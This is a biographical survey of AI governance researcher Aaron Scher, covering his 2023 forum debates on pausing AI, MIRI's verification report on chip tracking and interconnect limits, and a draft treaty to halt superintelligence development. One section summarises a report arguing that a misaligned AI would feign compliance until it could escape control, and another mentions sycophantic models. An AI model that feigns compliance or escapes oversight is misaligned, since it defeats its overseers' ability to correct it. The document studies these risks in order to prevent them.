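# Aaron Scher: career and work in AI safety and AI governance

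## From Pitzer College to alignment research, 2022 to mid-2024

Aaron Scher is a researcher on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that warns of extinction risk from superintelligent AI. The team does technical research to support AI regulation and international agreements. Scher mainly studies verification, which is how countries that had agreed to limit AI development could check that the others were complying. He moved to verification from alignment research, which he took up after a psychology degree and a period of organising students and learning to do research.

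A few terms recur in his work. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and agreements through which societies steer the development and use of AI. Superintelligence means AI that substantially outperforms human experts at all cognitive tasks. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training compute matters for governance because very large training runs need large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas.

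### Study, student groups and training programmes

Most of the dates for these years come from *Aaron Scher*, a short staff biography published by MIRI. Scher graduated from Pitzer College in 2022 with a bachelor's degree in psychology and moved into AI safety soon afterwards. Pitzer is one of the Claremont Colleges, a group of neighbouring colleges in southern California, and Scher writes in his EA Forum profile that he organised university groups there. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He also writes in the profile that alignment is his top priority.

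After graduating, Scher spent about a year improving his skills and doing field-building, which in AI safety usually means recruiting newcomers and running groups or courses for them. MIRI names no employer for that year. He did live on a grant at some point, which he mentioned in a forum discussion about whether funders should support people for several years at a time. He thought they probably should, but he saw a drawback. Someone who must reapply every year finds it about as easy to change direction as to continue, whereas a three-year grant makes continuing easier, even when the work is no longer the best use of their time. He expected this to matter most for junior people who were still moving between topics, and said his own grant had made him less likely to switch.

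In summer 2023 he began independent alignment research through MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which provides newcomers to AI safety with teaching and a research mentor. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports 60 scholars and 15 mentors in that round, the program's fourth. About 88% of the scholars had at least a bachelor's degree, 13% had a doctorate and 30% were still students, so a recent graduate was not unusual. MIRI does not name Scher's mentor or project. Years later, Scher guessed from the many projects he had seen at MATS symposiums that a strong scholar could finish two to five small projects during the program, each about the size of a research blog post.

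Scher then went from being mentored to managing four teams at SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs mentors with junior researchers. MIRI gives its full name as the Supervised Program in Alignment Research. The teams worked on sycophancy and interpretability. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when the user objects to it. Developers want accurate answers, but training on human approval can reward agreeable ones, which makes sycophancy an alignment problem, and one small enough to test. Interpretability is the study of models' internal workings, including which computations produce an answer. MIRI lists no publications from the four teams, so their findings cannot be assessed here.

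In MIRI's July 2026 podcast *International Coordination and the AI Off-Switch with Aaron Scher*, Scher discusses his career and his views on AI risk, and ends with advice for people entering the field. His forum writing, though, is the best evidence of what he thought between 2022 and mid-2024.

### The debate over a pause, 2023

In September 2023 the EA Forum held an AI Pause Debate Week on whether governments or companies should halt the development of more capable AI. In her contribution, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose expected countries outside a pause to catch up, which would pressure governments to lift it quickly and so make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely. She also opposed a worldwide moratorium, because she thought the global authority needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

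A reader who described himself as a "non-AI guy" asked in the comments why a worldwide stop would not simply give humanity extra time with no downside. Scher replied that he saw little value in extra time before transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) except through its effect on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. He relied on the "astronomical waste" argument. A future civilisation could contain enormously more people, with better lives, so if the risk were the same either way, time in that future would be worth far more than time now. He also thought the moral value of the present world might be negative, given factory farming and the suffering of wild animals and people. He called this argument weird and said that it almost never affected what he did. He gave little weight to a further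 argument, that earlier AI might reduce other dangers by speeding up vaccine research.

Another participant answered with a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the astronomical waste argument. Bostrom had calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Scher had assumed equal risk in his comparison, so this does not contradict him, and the disagreement depends only on whether delay makes catastrophe less likely.

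The same participant asked Scher for his probability of doom if developers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, within ten years. Scher disliked the question because he felt people used it to push others into agreeing with them. He answered that at a gut level he expected humanity to die. He put the chance at about 60% on his "inside view", meaning the arguments as he saw them himself, and at about 40% all things considered. People who draw this distinction usually get the second number by adjusting the first for the chance that their reasoning is wrong and for the views of those who disagree. Scher did not explain his adjustment, and he gave the figures during an irritable exchange for which he later half apologised. They are a fair guide to how worried he was in the autumn of 2023, but it would be unfair to hold him to them as a forecast.

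The other participant thought that a 40% chance of catastrophe must make a pause extremely valuable. Scher found it "pretty unclear" whether extra time at that point would lower the risk at all, and wrote that his estimate of the danger was not the source of the disagreement. He compared the other participant's reasoning to an argument about recycling in which an environmentalist asks whether the other person even cares about the environment.

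He had given his reasons in a post from that period, *It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better*, and defended them in replies to readers. One was that a dangerous system that arrives soon may try to take control before companies and governments have deployed AI everywhere. Scher thought such an attempt less likely to succeed than one made in a world already full of AI. Another was that the rest of the world gets involved in a slow transition, so the people most worried about extinction have a smaller share of the influence over it. He granted that AI safety research would probably be less neglected in that case. When a reader concluded that slow transitions must be harder to steer, Scher backed away from the general claim, said he had phrased the point badly, and wrote that every kind of transition looked hard to steer.

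Other readers pressed him on what people could do with the time. One thought he was assuming that no pause could last long enough for developers to build an aligned AI, which could then help to keep the world safe. Scher answered that building such an AI was a large part of the plan behind the post, though he had not spelled it out. He favoured centralised development because a single leading project would have more time for safety work and for securing the world against other dangerous systems. Another reader expected governments to set up controls after a first failure. Scher thought that reasonably likely, but said nobody yet knew how to do it. Working out how such controls could work later became his job. Soon after this post he published *Five neglected work areas that could reduce AI risk*, which turned from the timing of AI to work he thought too few people were doing.

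Although Scher had doubts about delay, he did not oppose pausing early. He disputed two arguments made by a supporter of a conditional pause, which would begin only when AI reaches a stated level of danger.

The supporter expected AI progress to be slower by the time the pause began, apparently because developers could not keep increasing training compute at the same rate. Scher countered that AI systems might by then be doing AI research themselves, and that a pause that locked such systems away would build up a large overhang, meaning progress that becomes available all at once when the pause ends.

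The supporter also thought that clearer evidence of danger would create the political will for a longer pause. But Scher argued that the length of a pause depends partly on what a society gives up with each further day of waiting, relative to the risk of catastrophe if it resumes. More capable AI raises both. He did not know which would rise faster, but he thought the losses from waiting could rise sharply. He found it reasonable to expect that a later increase in scale, of say five times, might automate another 1% to 7% of a nation's economy, and even a month's delay would then be a huge loss. A pause would depend on how decision-makers saw these losses, and in 2023 most of them did not yet see them. He also expected the race between developers to get steadily worse. He therefore concluded that a long pause would be much easier to bring about early than late.

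Scher's two positions are compatible, since the first is about whether delay reduces risk and the second is about when a pause is politically feasible. Someone who came to believe that delay reduces risk would have reason, by his second argument, to seek a pause soon. Scher supported an international treaty in his later work at MIRI.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

Several times in 2023 and early 2024, Scher considered the possibility that AI systems could soon do most alignment research. If they can, a few more years of human work matter less, which makes delay less valuable.

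When OpenAI set up its "superalignment" team to work on aligning superintelligence, Scher asked how the team would work with researchers elsewhere and what it needed from them. He was worried that OpenAI was making itself a single point of failure. As he read its plan, the company intended to build superintelligence within about ten years and was relying on its own team to solve the safety problems in time. He reasoned that if nobody could stop OpenAI, outsiders might do best to help that team succeed. Answering another question, he recommended a document by Anthropic, a rival AI company, on why safety researchers might need powerful models. Anthropic's reasons were that some dangers and some safety methods appear only in large systems, and that researchers have to see whether a fix still works as models grow.

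He also considered whether funders in effective altruism should save money now to buy AI research labour later. He put the chance that they should be saving significant sums at more than 20%, and described several ways the plan could fail. Demand for the best chips might make automated labour as expensive as human labour for the same work. A government might restrict the use of AI, or a company might reserve its best model for cancer research. Human labour might also remain the bottleneck, because people still had to give the instructions and check the output, and more computing would then help little. He expected a phase of partial automation first, in which funders could usefully spend perhaps tens of millions of dollars, and then full automation, in which they could spend hundreds of millions. But money spent in the second phase might come too late. He thought humanity would very probably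 lose control if AI systems were doing research with no people involved and nobody had already aligned them, so the crucial alignment work would have to be done before then.

In January 2024 Jeremy Gillen and a co-author he calls Peter published *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, a long report on what happens when AI becomes able to do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They argued that such an AI must be good at steering towards outcomes, because the work has to be specified by its outcome and unforeseen obstacles keep coming up. It must also keep learning, so its abilities would change after training. Developers train AI by rewarding its outward behaviour, and many different internal goals fit the same behaviour, so Gillen and Peter thought the AI would probably end up with goals that nobody intended. People would then struggle to get useful research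 out of it while keeping it contained, and if it escaped and pursued those goals, humans would be unlikely to survive. They thought current methods were unlikely to produce safe AI, though they did not call it impossible. They counted alignment research among the dangerous kinds of work, and named OpenAI's superalignment team as the most prominent group relying on AI to do it.

Scher was not persuaded. He commented that he had only skimmed the report, but that it did not engage with the questions his own view depended on. He was not confident that the problems in its section on training would arise in practice. He objected in particular to the idea that an AI's restraints might form an outer shell around the part of it that pursues goals, and called that section speculative. Gillen was surprised, because he considered the section solid if one accepted the earlier steps. He replied that outer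 shells were common, and gave the example of the instinct to breathe in when a person is trying to hold their breath. He thought such cases showed that training on behaviour leaves part of the system undetermined, whether or not any particular problem arose.

They also disagreed about how well people could check research done by AI. Scher described a procedure in which a possibly untrustworthy model, GPT-5 in his example, does some research and people examine it carefully with the best tools available, including debates between AI systems. Developers then use the approved research to train GPT-6 to do good work. Gillen accepted that such tools might make people about 20% more accurate at evaluating deliberately misleading research, but he thought the procedure needed far more than that. Their disagreement was partly one of degree, and neither had measurements from the kind of systems they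 were discussing.

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. A later commenter on the report concluded that its focus on novel science had been a mistake. The report had listed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of such science, and as far as the commenter could tell, the systems behind the new proof behaved well and attempted nothing like a takeover. That weakens the link the report drew between scientific ability and danger, and so gives some support to Scher's scepticism. It does not refute the report's argument, because one of its authors had also argued in the comments that misaligned systems would at first comply, or appear to, until they could act without consequences.

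The authors presented their views as their own, not those of MIRI or of "other researchers at MIRI", wording that indicates they were MIRI researchers themselves. Scher was therefore arguing with MIRI researchers about six months before he joined the institute in July 2024.

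## Joining MIRI and the verification report, 2024

By the time Scher joined MIRI, the institute had itself turned from alignment research towards governance. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He soon realised that someone would have to align such an AI with human values, and alignment became the institute's main research subject. According to MIRI's own history, its leaders had grown pessimistic by 2020 because progress was slow at the institute and across the field. In 2023, after ChatGPT set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk, they shifted much of their effort to explaining the danger to a broad audience.

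According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, the institute had become less and less confident that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) for a very long time. It continued some technical research but now gave top priority to public communication and policy change. Any government that agreed to stop would want to know that its rivals had stopped too, and working out how to verify this takes engineering as well as diplomacy.

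### The Technical Governance Team

Lisa Thiergart joined MIRI as research manager in summer 2023 and founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024. She had studied computer science and machine learning. As a MATS scholar, she had helped pioneer activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal state while it runs.

Two of Scher's other colleagues became regular co-authors. Peter Barnett, who has a master's degree in physics, joined MIRI in December 2022 and at first worked on alignment. According to MIRI, his work on the governance team covers the uses and limits of AI evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and their place in regulation. David Abecassis was lead designer of the strategy video game Teamfight Tactics, then studied competition between the United States and China as a MATS scholar, with Thiergart as his mentor.

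Thiergart has since left MIRI, which now lists her as a former research lead. According to her MATS profile, she was later a senior director at the Institute for Security and Technology, then founder and chief executive of Security Level 5. That company works on data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

Scher joined five months after the team began. He has not explained in his published writing why he moved to governance, though he talks about his career in the MIRI podcast. His forum posts from 2023 only hint at his reasons. He preferred an early pause to a late one, which would be a reason to work on verification, but he also doubted the value of delay, and MIRI's strategy depends on the view that delay reduces the risk. He may have changed his mind, or thought that governments should have the option to pause whether or not they used it.

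### The verification report

In November 2024 the team published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of nearly 150 pages that also appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2025. It examines how the governments of the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. It defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. Thiergart led the project and supplied the initial ideas. Scher did most of the writing, and most of the analysis and research on mechanisms.

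Scher and Thiergart assumed that the major powers would want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assumed that the states trying to cheat would be the most capable ones, with physical possession of their own chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on evasion. They wanted to make cheating much harder for such states, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, but did not expect to make it impossible. They thought weaker measures could still help in combination. The survey did not cover enforcement, meaning what other countries do once they detect a violation.

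They organised the material around three policy goals, chosen because each illustrates a different set of mechanisms, and did not claim that these were the best goals for a treaty. They left a more ambitious goal, a global pause, for later work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues addressed it in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

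Inspectors could locate AI chips by counting those in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure that none left. Alternatively, servers in known places could send a signal to a chip and time its reply, which limits how far away it can be. The chip would sign the reply with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could hide that. Fewer than 20 factories made such chips, so it would be easier to track new ones from the factory.

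**Checking that known chips are not doing a large training run.** The size of a run is a rough proxy for danger, and Scher and Thiergart expected it to become a worse one, because danger can also come from adapting or running a finished model. Under their scheme, operators would log what their chips did and show that the unexplained chip time was too little for a violation. Inspectors could test the log by repeating small segments of a declared run in a data centre that both sides trusted. They could also record the power use and network traffic of an approved job while they watched the code, and later check that the chips still showed the same pattern. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it.

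A country that tests a rival's model needs to confirm that it has the right model, while the rival needs to keep the model secret. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only approved code, could compute a digital fingerprint of the model during the test and again when the model is in use. Matching fingerprints would show that the developer had not substituted a weaker model for the test.

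Scher and Thiergart rated each mechanism's feasibility and estimated how long it would take to design and introduce. A "high" rating meant they knew of no major technical hurdle. A "medium" rating meant the mechanism required some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year.

| Mechanism | Feasibility and time | What the monitored country must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts by inspectors | High, under 1 year | Visits to data centres |
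| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High, under 1 year | Safe contact with its AI staff |
| Interconnect limits | High, under 1 or 2 years | Visits and cameras, but no access to code |
| Signatures of power use and network traffic | High, under 2 years | Temporary access to code |
| Location checks by timed signals | High, 2 to 4 years | Disclosure of each chip's rough position |
| Matching tested and deployed models | Medium, 1 to 4 years | Use of protected hardware and approved code |
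| Repeating parts of declared runs | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Code, data and model weights, in a trusted data centre |
| FlexHEG | Medium, 2 to 5 years | New hardware, or brief access to existing chips |

They described the ratings as quick, preliminary estimates in which they had low confidence. The ratings also all assume strong political will, as does the rest of the survey. They are more useful for ranking the mechanisms than for planning a schedule.

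### Access in place of technology

Several of the mechanisms that would best protect a country's secrets were not ready in 2024. Scher and Thiergart's central claim was that a country could often make up for missing technology by granting inspectors more access. Inspectors could count chips in person if the hardware could not yet verify their location, and could read the code if no sealed processor could report what a chip was doing. They could also sit beside the developers during an evaluation if the protected hardware turned out to be insecure.

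Inspections would compromise secrecy, and the two researchers thought a government might come to guard its AI code and model weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They suggested that inspectors who saw such material could live on site, with restricted communication home, until it was out of date. That might take months or a couple of years if AI was advancing quickly.

The claim is most convincing for counting chips, since arms control treaties already provide for inspections and continuous monitoring of weapons sites. It is weaker for evaluations, because an inspector with full access can confirm that a test took place but not that it measures what matters. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) acknowledges that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Inspectors also cannot count chips at a site they don't know about. The survey assumes political will,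 so the claim leaves open whether governments would admit the inspectors.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) had covered part of the same subject three months earlier. It described ten methods and sorted them by the cooperation they require. A country can use satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without its rival's consent. It needs consent to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers, and an agreement on chip design before chips can report their location or any forbidden use. Barnett was a co-author, listed as independent.

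Wasil and colleagues gave more attention than Scher and Thiergart to precedents, such as the 18 inspections a year under the New START nuclear treaty, and matched each method with a way of evading it. Scher and Thiergart's later report covered model evaluations and the use of finished models, which Wasil and colleagues had left to future work. Scher and Thiergart also estimated readiness and examined much more closely how to tell one kind of computation from another. Wasil and colleagues considered heat and energy monitoring a useful starting point for finding secret data centres, though they accepted that coarse energy measurements might reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart put more emphasis on this limit, because they expected determined states to stay below the detectable level by using many small sites.

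### How interconnect limits would work

The mechanism Scher and Thiergart worked out in most detail was a cap on the speed of the links between pods, their term for groups of chips. In a common way of training large models, each pod holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After each step, the pods exchange and average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each of the model's parameters, so that all the copies stay the same. Each exchange is therefore about as large as the model.

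Running a finished model, called inference, needs far less communication than training. Each pod can take in text and return text without coordinating with other pods. Under an interconnect limit, chips inside a pod would keep their fast links, of 400 gigabits per second or more, but the pod's outside connection would be too slow for gradients. Inspectors and cameras could check the cables and switches without seeing any code or data. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had already discussed manufacturing chips in fixed sets with similar restrictions. Scher and Thiergart's version relies on networking equipment, so operators could install it around chips they already own.

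They illustrated the idea with Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and which Meta trained largely on pods of 128 chips. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients takes up about 810 gigabytes. Each pod would have to send and receive that much in every training step, which lasted about 6.2 seconds. That comes to 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

For inference, they started from Meta's report that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would read about 40,000. Each token takes at most 17 bits to transmit, so the pod needs about 85 kilobytes per second of bandwidth. Training needs roughly 1.5 million times as much.

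Scher and Thiergart suggested a cap of 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second, in each direction. That is somewhat more than text inference requires, but a single exchange of gradients at that speed would take about 75 days.

A cheat would adapt the training method to the cap, for example by exchanging gradients less often. In published experiments, pods training a small model of 150 million parameters had gone 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of performance, but a model of 1.1 billion did somewhat worse even with 125 steps. The cheat could also compress the gradients, which researchers had shrunk 117-fold when fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrower task). Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold saving from each technique, which would reduce the requirement from 131 gigabytes per second to 13.1 megabytes per second. The cap is still about 100 times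 lower than that, so training would be about 100 times slower, the slowdown they were aiming for.

The cheat could also split the model by layers, so that each pod holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Those results are much smaller than a full set of gradients. Scher and Thiergart considered a case in which the cheat claims that 128 pods are running inference but secretly uses them to train one very deep model this way. The cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if compression improved this a hundredfold, compared with about 2.6 million per second in Llama's training.

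The cap would hinder honest operators too, because loading Llama into a pod would take the same 75 days. The proposed remedy was a physical switch that opens the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, with the details left to later work. A cheating operator could exchange gradients during those openings, but at 6.2 seconds a step, a pod would complete nearly 28,000 steps between openings, far more than the 500 in the experiments.

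Some ways round the cap do not depend on clever training methods:

- A state could hide a radio transmitter in the pod. A connection as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggested enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.
- Developers could come to spend most of their training compute on generating synthetic data for the model to learn from. Generating data is inference, so the cap would hardly slow it.
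- A government could simply leave the agreement and reconnect the fast cables. The ease of changing the equipment is useful if the rules need adjusting, but it makes the mechanism a poor barrier to open withdrawal.

The cap would probably also rule out some legitimate work, such as generating images and video. Scher and Thiergart stressed that their figures are rough. They scaled up the inference speed from 16 chips to 128, and they multiplied savings from experiments on small models and on fine-tuning as if the two would combine perfectly. The gap between training and inference is wide enough that large errors of this kind would not close it. Whether it stays wide depends on progress in distributed training, and a 2026 study re-examined interconnect limits.

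### Why verification came to look harder

In December 2024 Scher presented the report in a series of posts on Bluesky and called interconnect limits "especially promising". He also wrote that verification had seemed harder the further he went into the details. His reasons included distributed training, algorithmic progress and the need to withstand state-level adversaries.

Distributed training spreads a single run over data centres that may be far apart. Inspectors who monitored only the largest sites would notice 100,000 chips in one place, but they could miss 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart thought that even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a state determined to cheat would pay the extra. To catch this, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller facilities, which would be more expensive and more intrusive.

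Algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips a cheater needs. The report relied on an estimate that training methods were becoming about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller sites.

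States can also use disguises that a company would find wasteful. Suppose that chips run at 40% of their capacity during training and 20% during inference, and inspectors hope to use this difference to tell the two apart. A state could slow its training to 20%. It would then need twice as much time or twice as many chips, but it might accept that to keep a programme secret. Scher and Thiergart therefore wanted temporary access to code when inspectors recorded the signature of an approved job, so that a cheat would have to imitate one specific pattern instead of inference in general.

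Scher and Thiergart expected their mechanisms to fail against superintelligent AI, which might find new ways to make chips or break the cryptography that some of the checks depend on. Scher still ended his post on the difficulties by insisting that "we have to do it". He and Thiergart thought that, with government backing, engineers could produce minimal versions of many mechanisms in months and sturdier ones in a few years. If governments waited for a disaster before starting, they might not have those years and would then have to rely heavily on inspectors with extensive access.

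## From a research agenda to a draft treaty, 2025

The verification report covered how governments could check an agreement, but not what they should agree to. Scher and his colleagues spent much of 2025 on that question. In March they sent the US government a comment on its planned AI Action Plan. Between May and November Scher co-wrote a research agenda, a paper on what a halt would require, a legal study and a full draft of an international agreement.

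### The research agenda

In May Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI, and listed research questions for each:

- Off Switch and Halt: governments build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally (the Off Switch), and later use them to stop frontier development together (the Halt).
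- US National Project: the US government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over AI development everywhere else.
- Light-Touch: governments regulate AI companies about as little as they did in 2025.
- Threat of Sabotage: countries hold each other's AI projects back by sabotage and deterrence.

Barnett and Scher thought that every scenario except the first carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, whether from loss of control over AI, misuse, war between great powers or permanent authoritarian rule. Building an Off Switch does not commit anyone to using it, so a government that doubts the danger could still support the preparations. In 2023 Scher had found it unclear whether extra time would lower the risk at all, but by 2025 he was recommending a halt.

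### Technical and legal requirements

In July, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis published *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). They worked out which technical measures various plans for governing AI would need, including other people's plans. All the plans required substantial control over AI chips, through tracking, data centre monitoring or limits on manufacturing. Most also required developers to secure their models and restrict open release, because nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. Most relied on some technology that was far from ready. They wanted international chip tracking to begin soon because it would get harder with time, and a government could start on it before choosing between the plans.

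A halt would also have to survive legal challenges. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) asked how far the US Constitution would let the government license AI models or classify AI research. Alex Mark, a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did most of the work under Scher's supervision, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), MIRI's page for the project. They concluded that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. Classifying research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government would be stopping speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. This complicates a halt that depends on restricting research. MIRI describes the study as a starting point because constitutional law is outside the team's expertise.

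### Scher's case for a treaty

Scher explained his own reasoning in an August talk at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). He compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so should brake early. He also thought alignment might take a long time, whereas a plan in which American companies race ahead of China would leave only a couple of months for it.

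He argued that a treaty would work. Governments would have to stop large training runs by finding the existing AI chips, tracking new ones and checking how all of them were being used. They would also have to ban some AI research, since better algorithms can make AI more capable without more chips, and they would need a way to deal with countries that broke the rules or never joined. He was confident that new chips could be tracked because he estimated that about three factories made the main processors for all of them.

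Scher cited nuclear arms control, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals as precedents. He claimed only that governments had done similar things before, and he pointed out that the comparison fails in some ways because private companies develop AI, its usefulness grows along with its danger, and far more money is at stake. He put the market for the ozone-damaging chemicals at about $10 billion and the stock market value of Nvidia alone at $4 trillion.

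He thought one difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence favours a treaty. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it too. This argument will persuade only leaders who expect the first superintelligence to be misaligned, because those who expect to control it still have a reason to race to build it.

### The draft agreement and its thresholds

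In November Scher and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Brian Abeyta contributed equally. They present the draft treaty as an example for negotiators to change, and its numbers as guesses. The halt they propose might last for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest working up to it in stages, beginning with a joint US-Chinese declaration and some exchange of information.

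The draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither. People could keep using existing models, but no further training run on one could exceed 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of the limits noted that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶.

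MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the team chose to limit training compute. The team would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and inspectors can check it from outside.

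Nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce superintelligence. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors fall as training grows, but their measure of error does not translate into real-world abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The team expected an agreement to take effect in one or two years, by which time better algorithms would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable, so it set the limit below the frontier and admitted that even this was a gamble. Another reader thought that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in 27 hours. If so, no threshold could be enforced, and the plan would have to rely on something else.

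### Registering the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, place it in a declared facility and register its location, chips and connections. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they were.

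Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the thresholds, and estimated when authorities would manage to register them:

| Cluster, in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
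| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row does not fit the 120-day deadline. The team estimates that countries would still be finding the smallest clusters in the second year. An unregistered set of 16 chips could also exceed the Monitored Threshold in a week, though it would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold.

Inspectors would then check how the registered chips were used, with the kinds of mechanism that Scher and Thiergart had surveyed in 2024. If the inspectors could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published four months before the draft, estimated that checks on data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Scher and Thiergart's own estimate was close to this.

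### One training run under the agreement

At the speeds in the table, a company with 1,000 H100s would take about three and a half days to train a new language model using 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The chips would already have to be in a registered facility. Before starting a training run, the company would report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that administers the agreement, and give the agency the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. The agency's staff would look at the data under supervision, with a log of who saw what. They could refuse the run if the company did not show them enough.

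American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or ask for changes. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. During training, the company would report any changes to the procedure and hand over copies of the unfinished model on request. The agency could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Afterwards it could test the finished model and use the results to revise the thresholds.

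The company would not be allowed to use the same 3 × 10²³ FLOP to improve a model from before the agreement, because that exceeds the limit for further training. The agency can exempt uses it considers safe, which might include medical or self-driving systems.

### Limits on research

The thresholds alone would soon become ineffective if algorithms kept improving at the rate that had worried Scher and Thiergart in 2024. Scher and colleagues expected that even home computers would eventually become dangerous. A single invention can also suddenly reduce the compute required. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold.

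The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on making or designing better AI chips. The agency would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

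In his talk, Scher called a research ban "only a little crazy". American law has a precedent for one, since it has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it since 1946. But he also said this doctrine might be unconstitutional. The main court case to test it, in 1979, concerned a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb and ended before a higher court could rule.

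Restrictions on research are harder to verify than those on chips. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, checking where they work and placing auditors inside former AI laboratories. Scher called this part of the plan a "question mark", and the team later admitted that it had no good, specific definition of the research it wanted to restrict.

### Who would decide and enforce

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus and oversee the agency. In an emergency, the agency could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. In the version Scher presented in August, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have done most of the monitoring. By November the team had given more of this work to the American and Chinese governments and their intelligence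 services.

A country that suspected a secret data centre could request a challenge inspection, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours if the council agreed. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on whistleblowers. The draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

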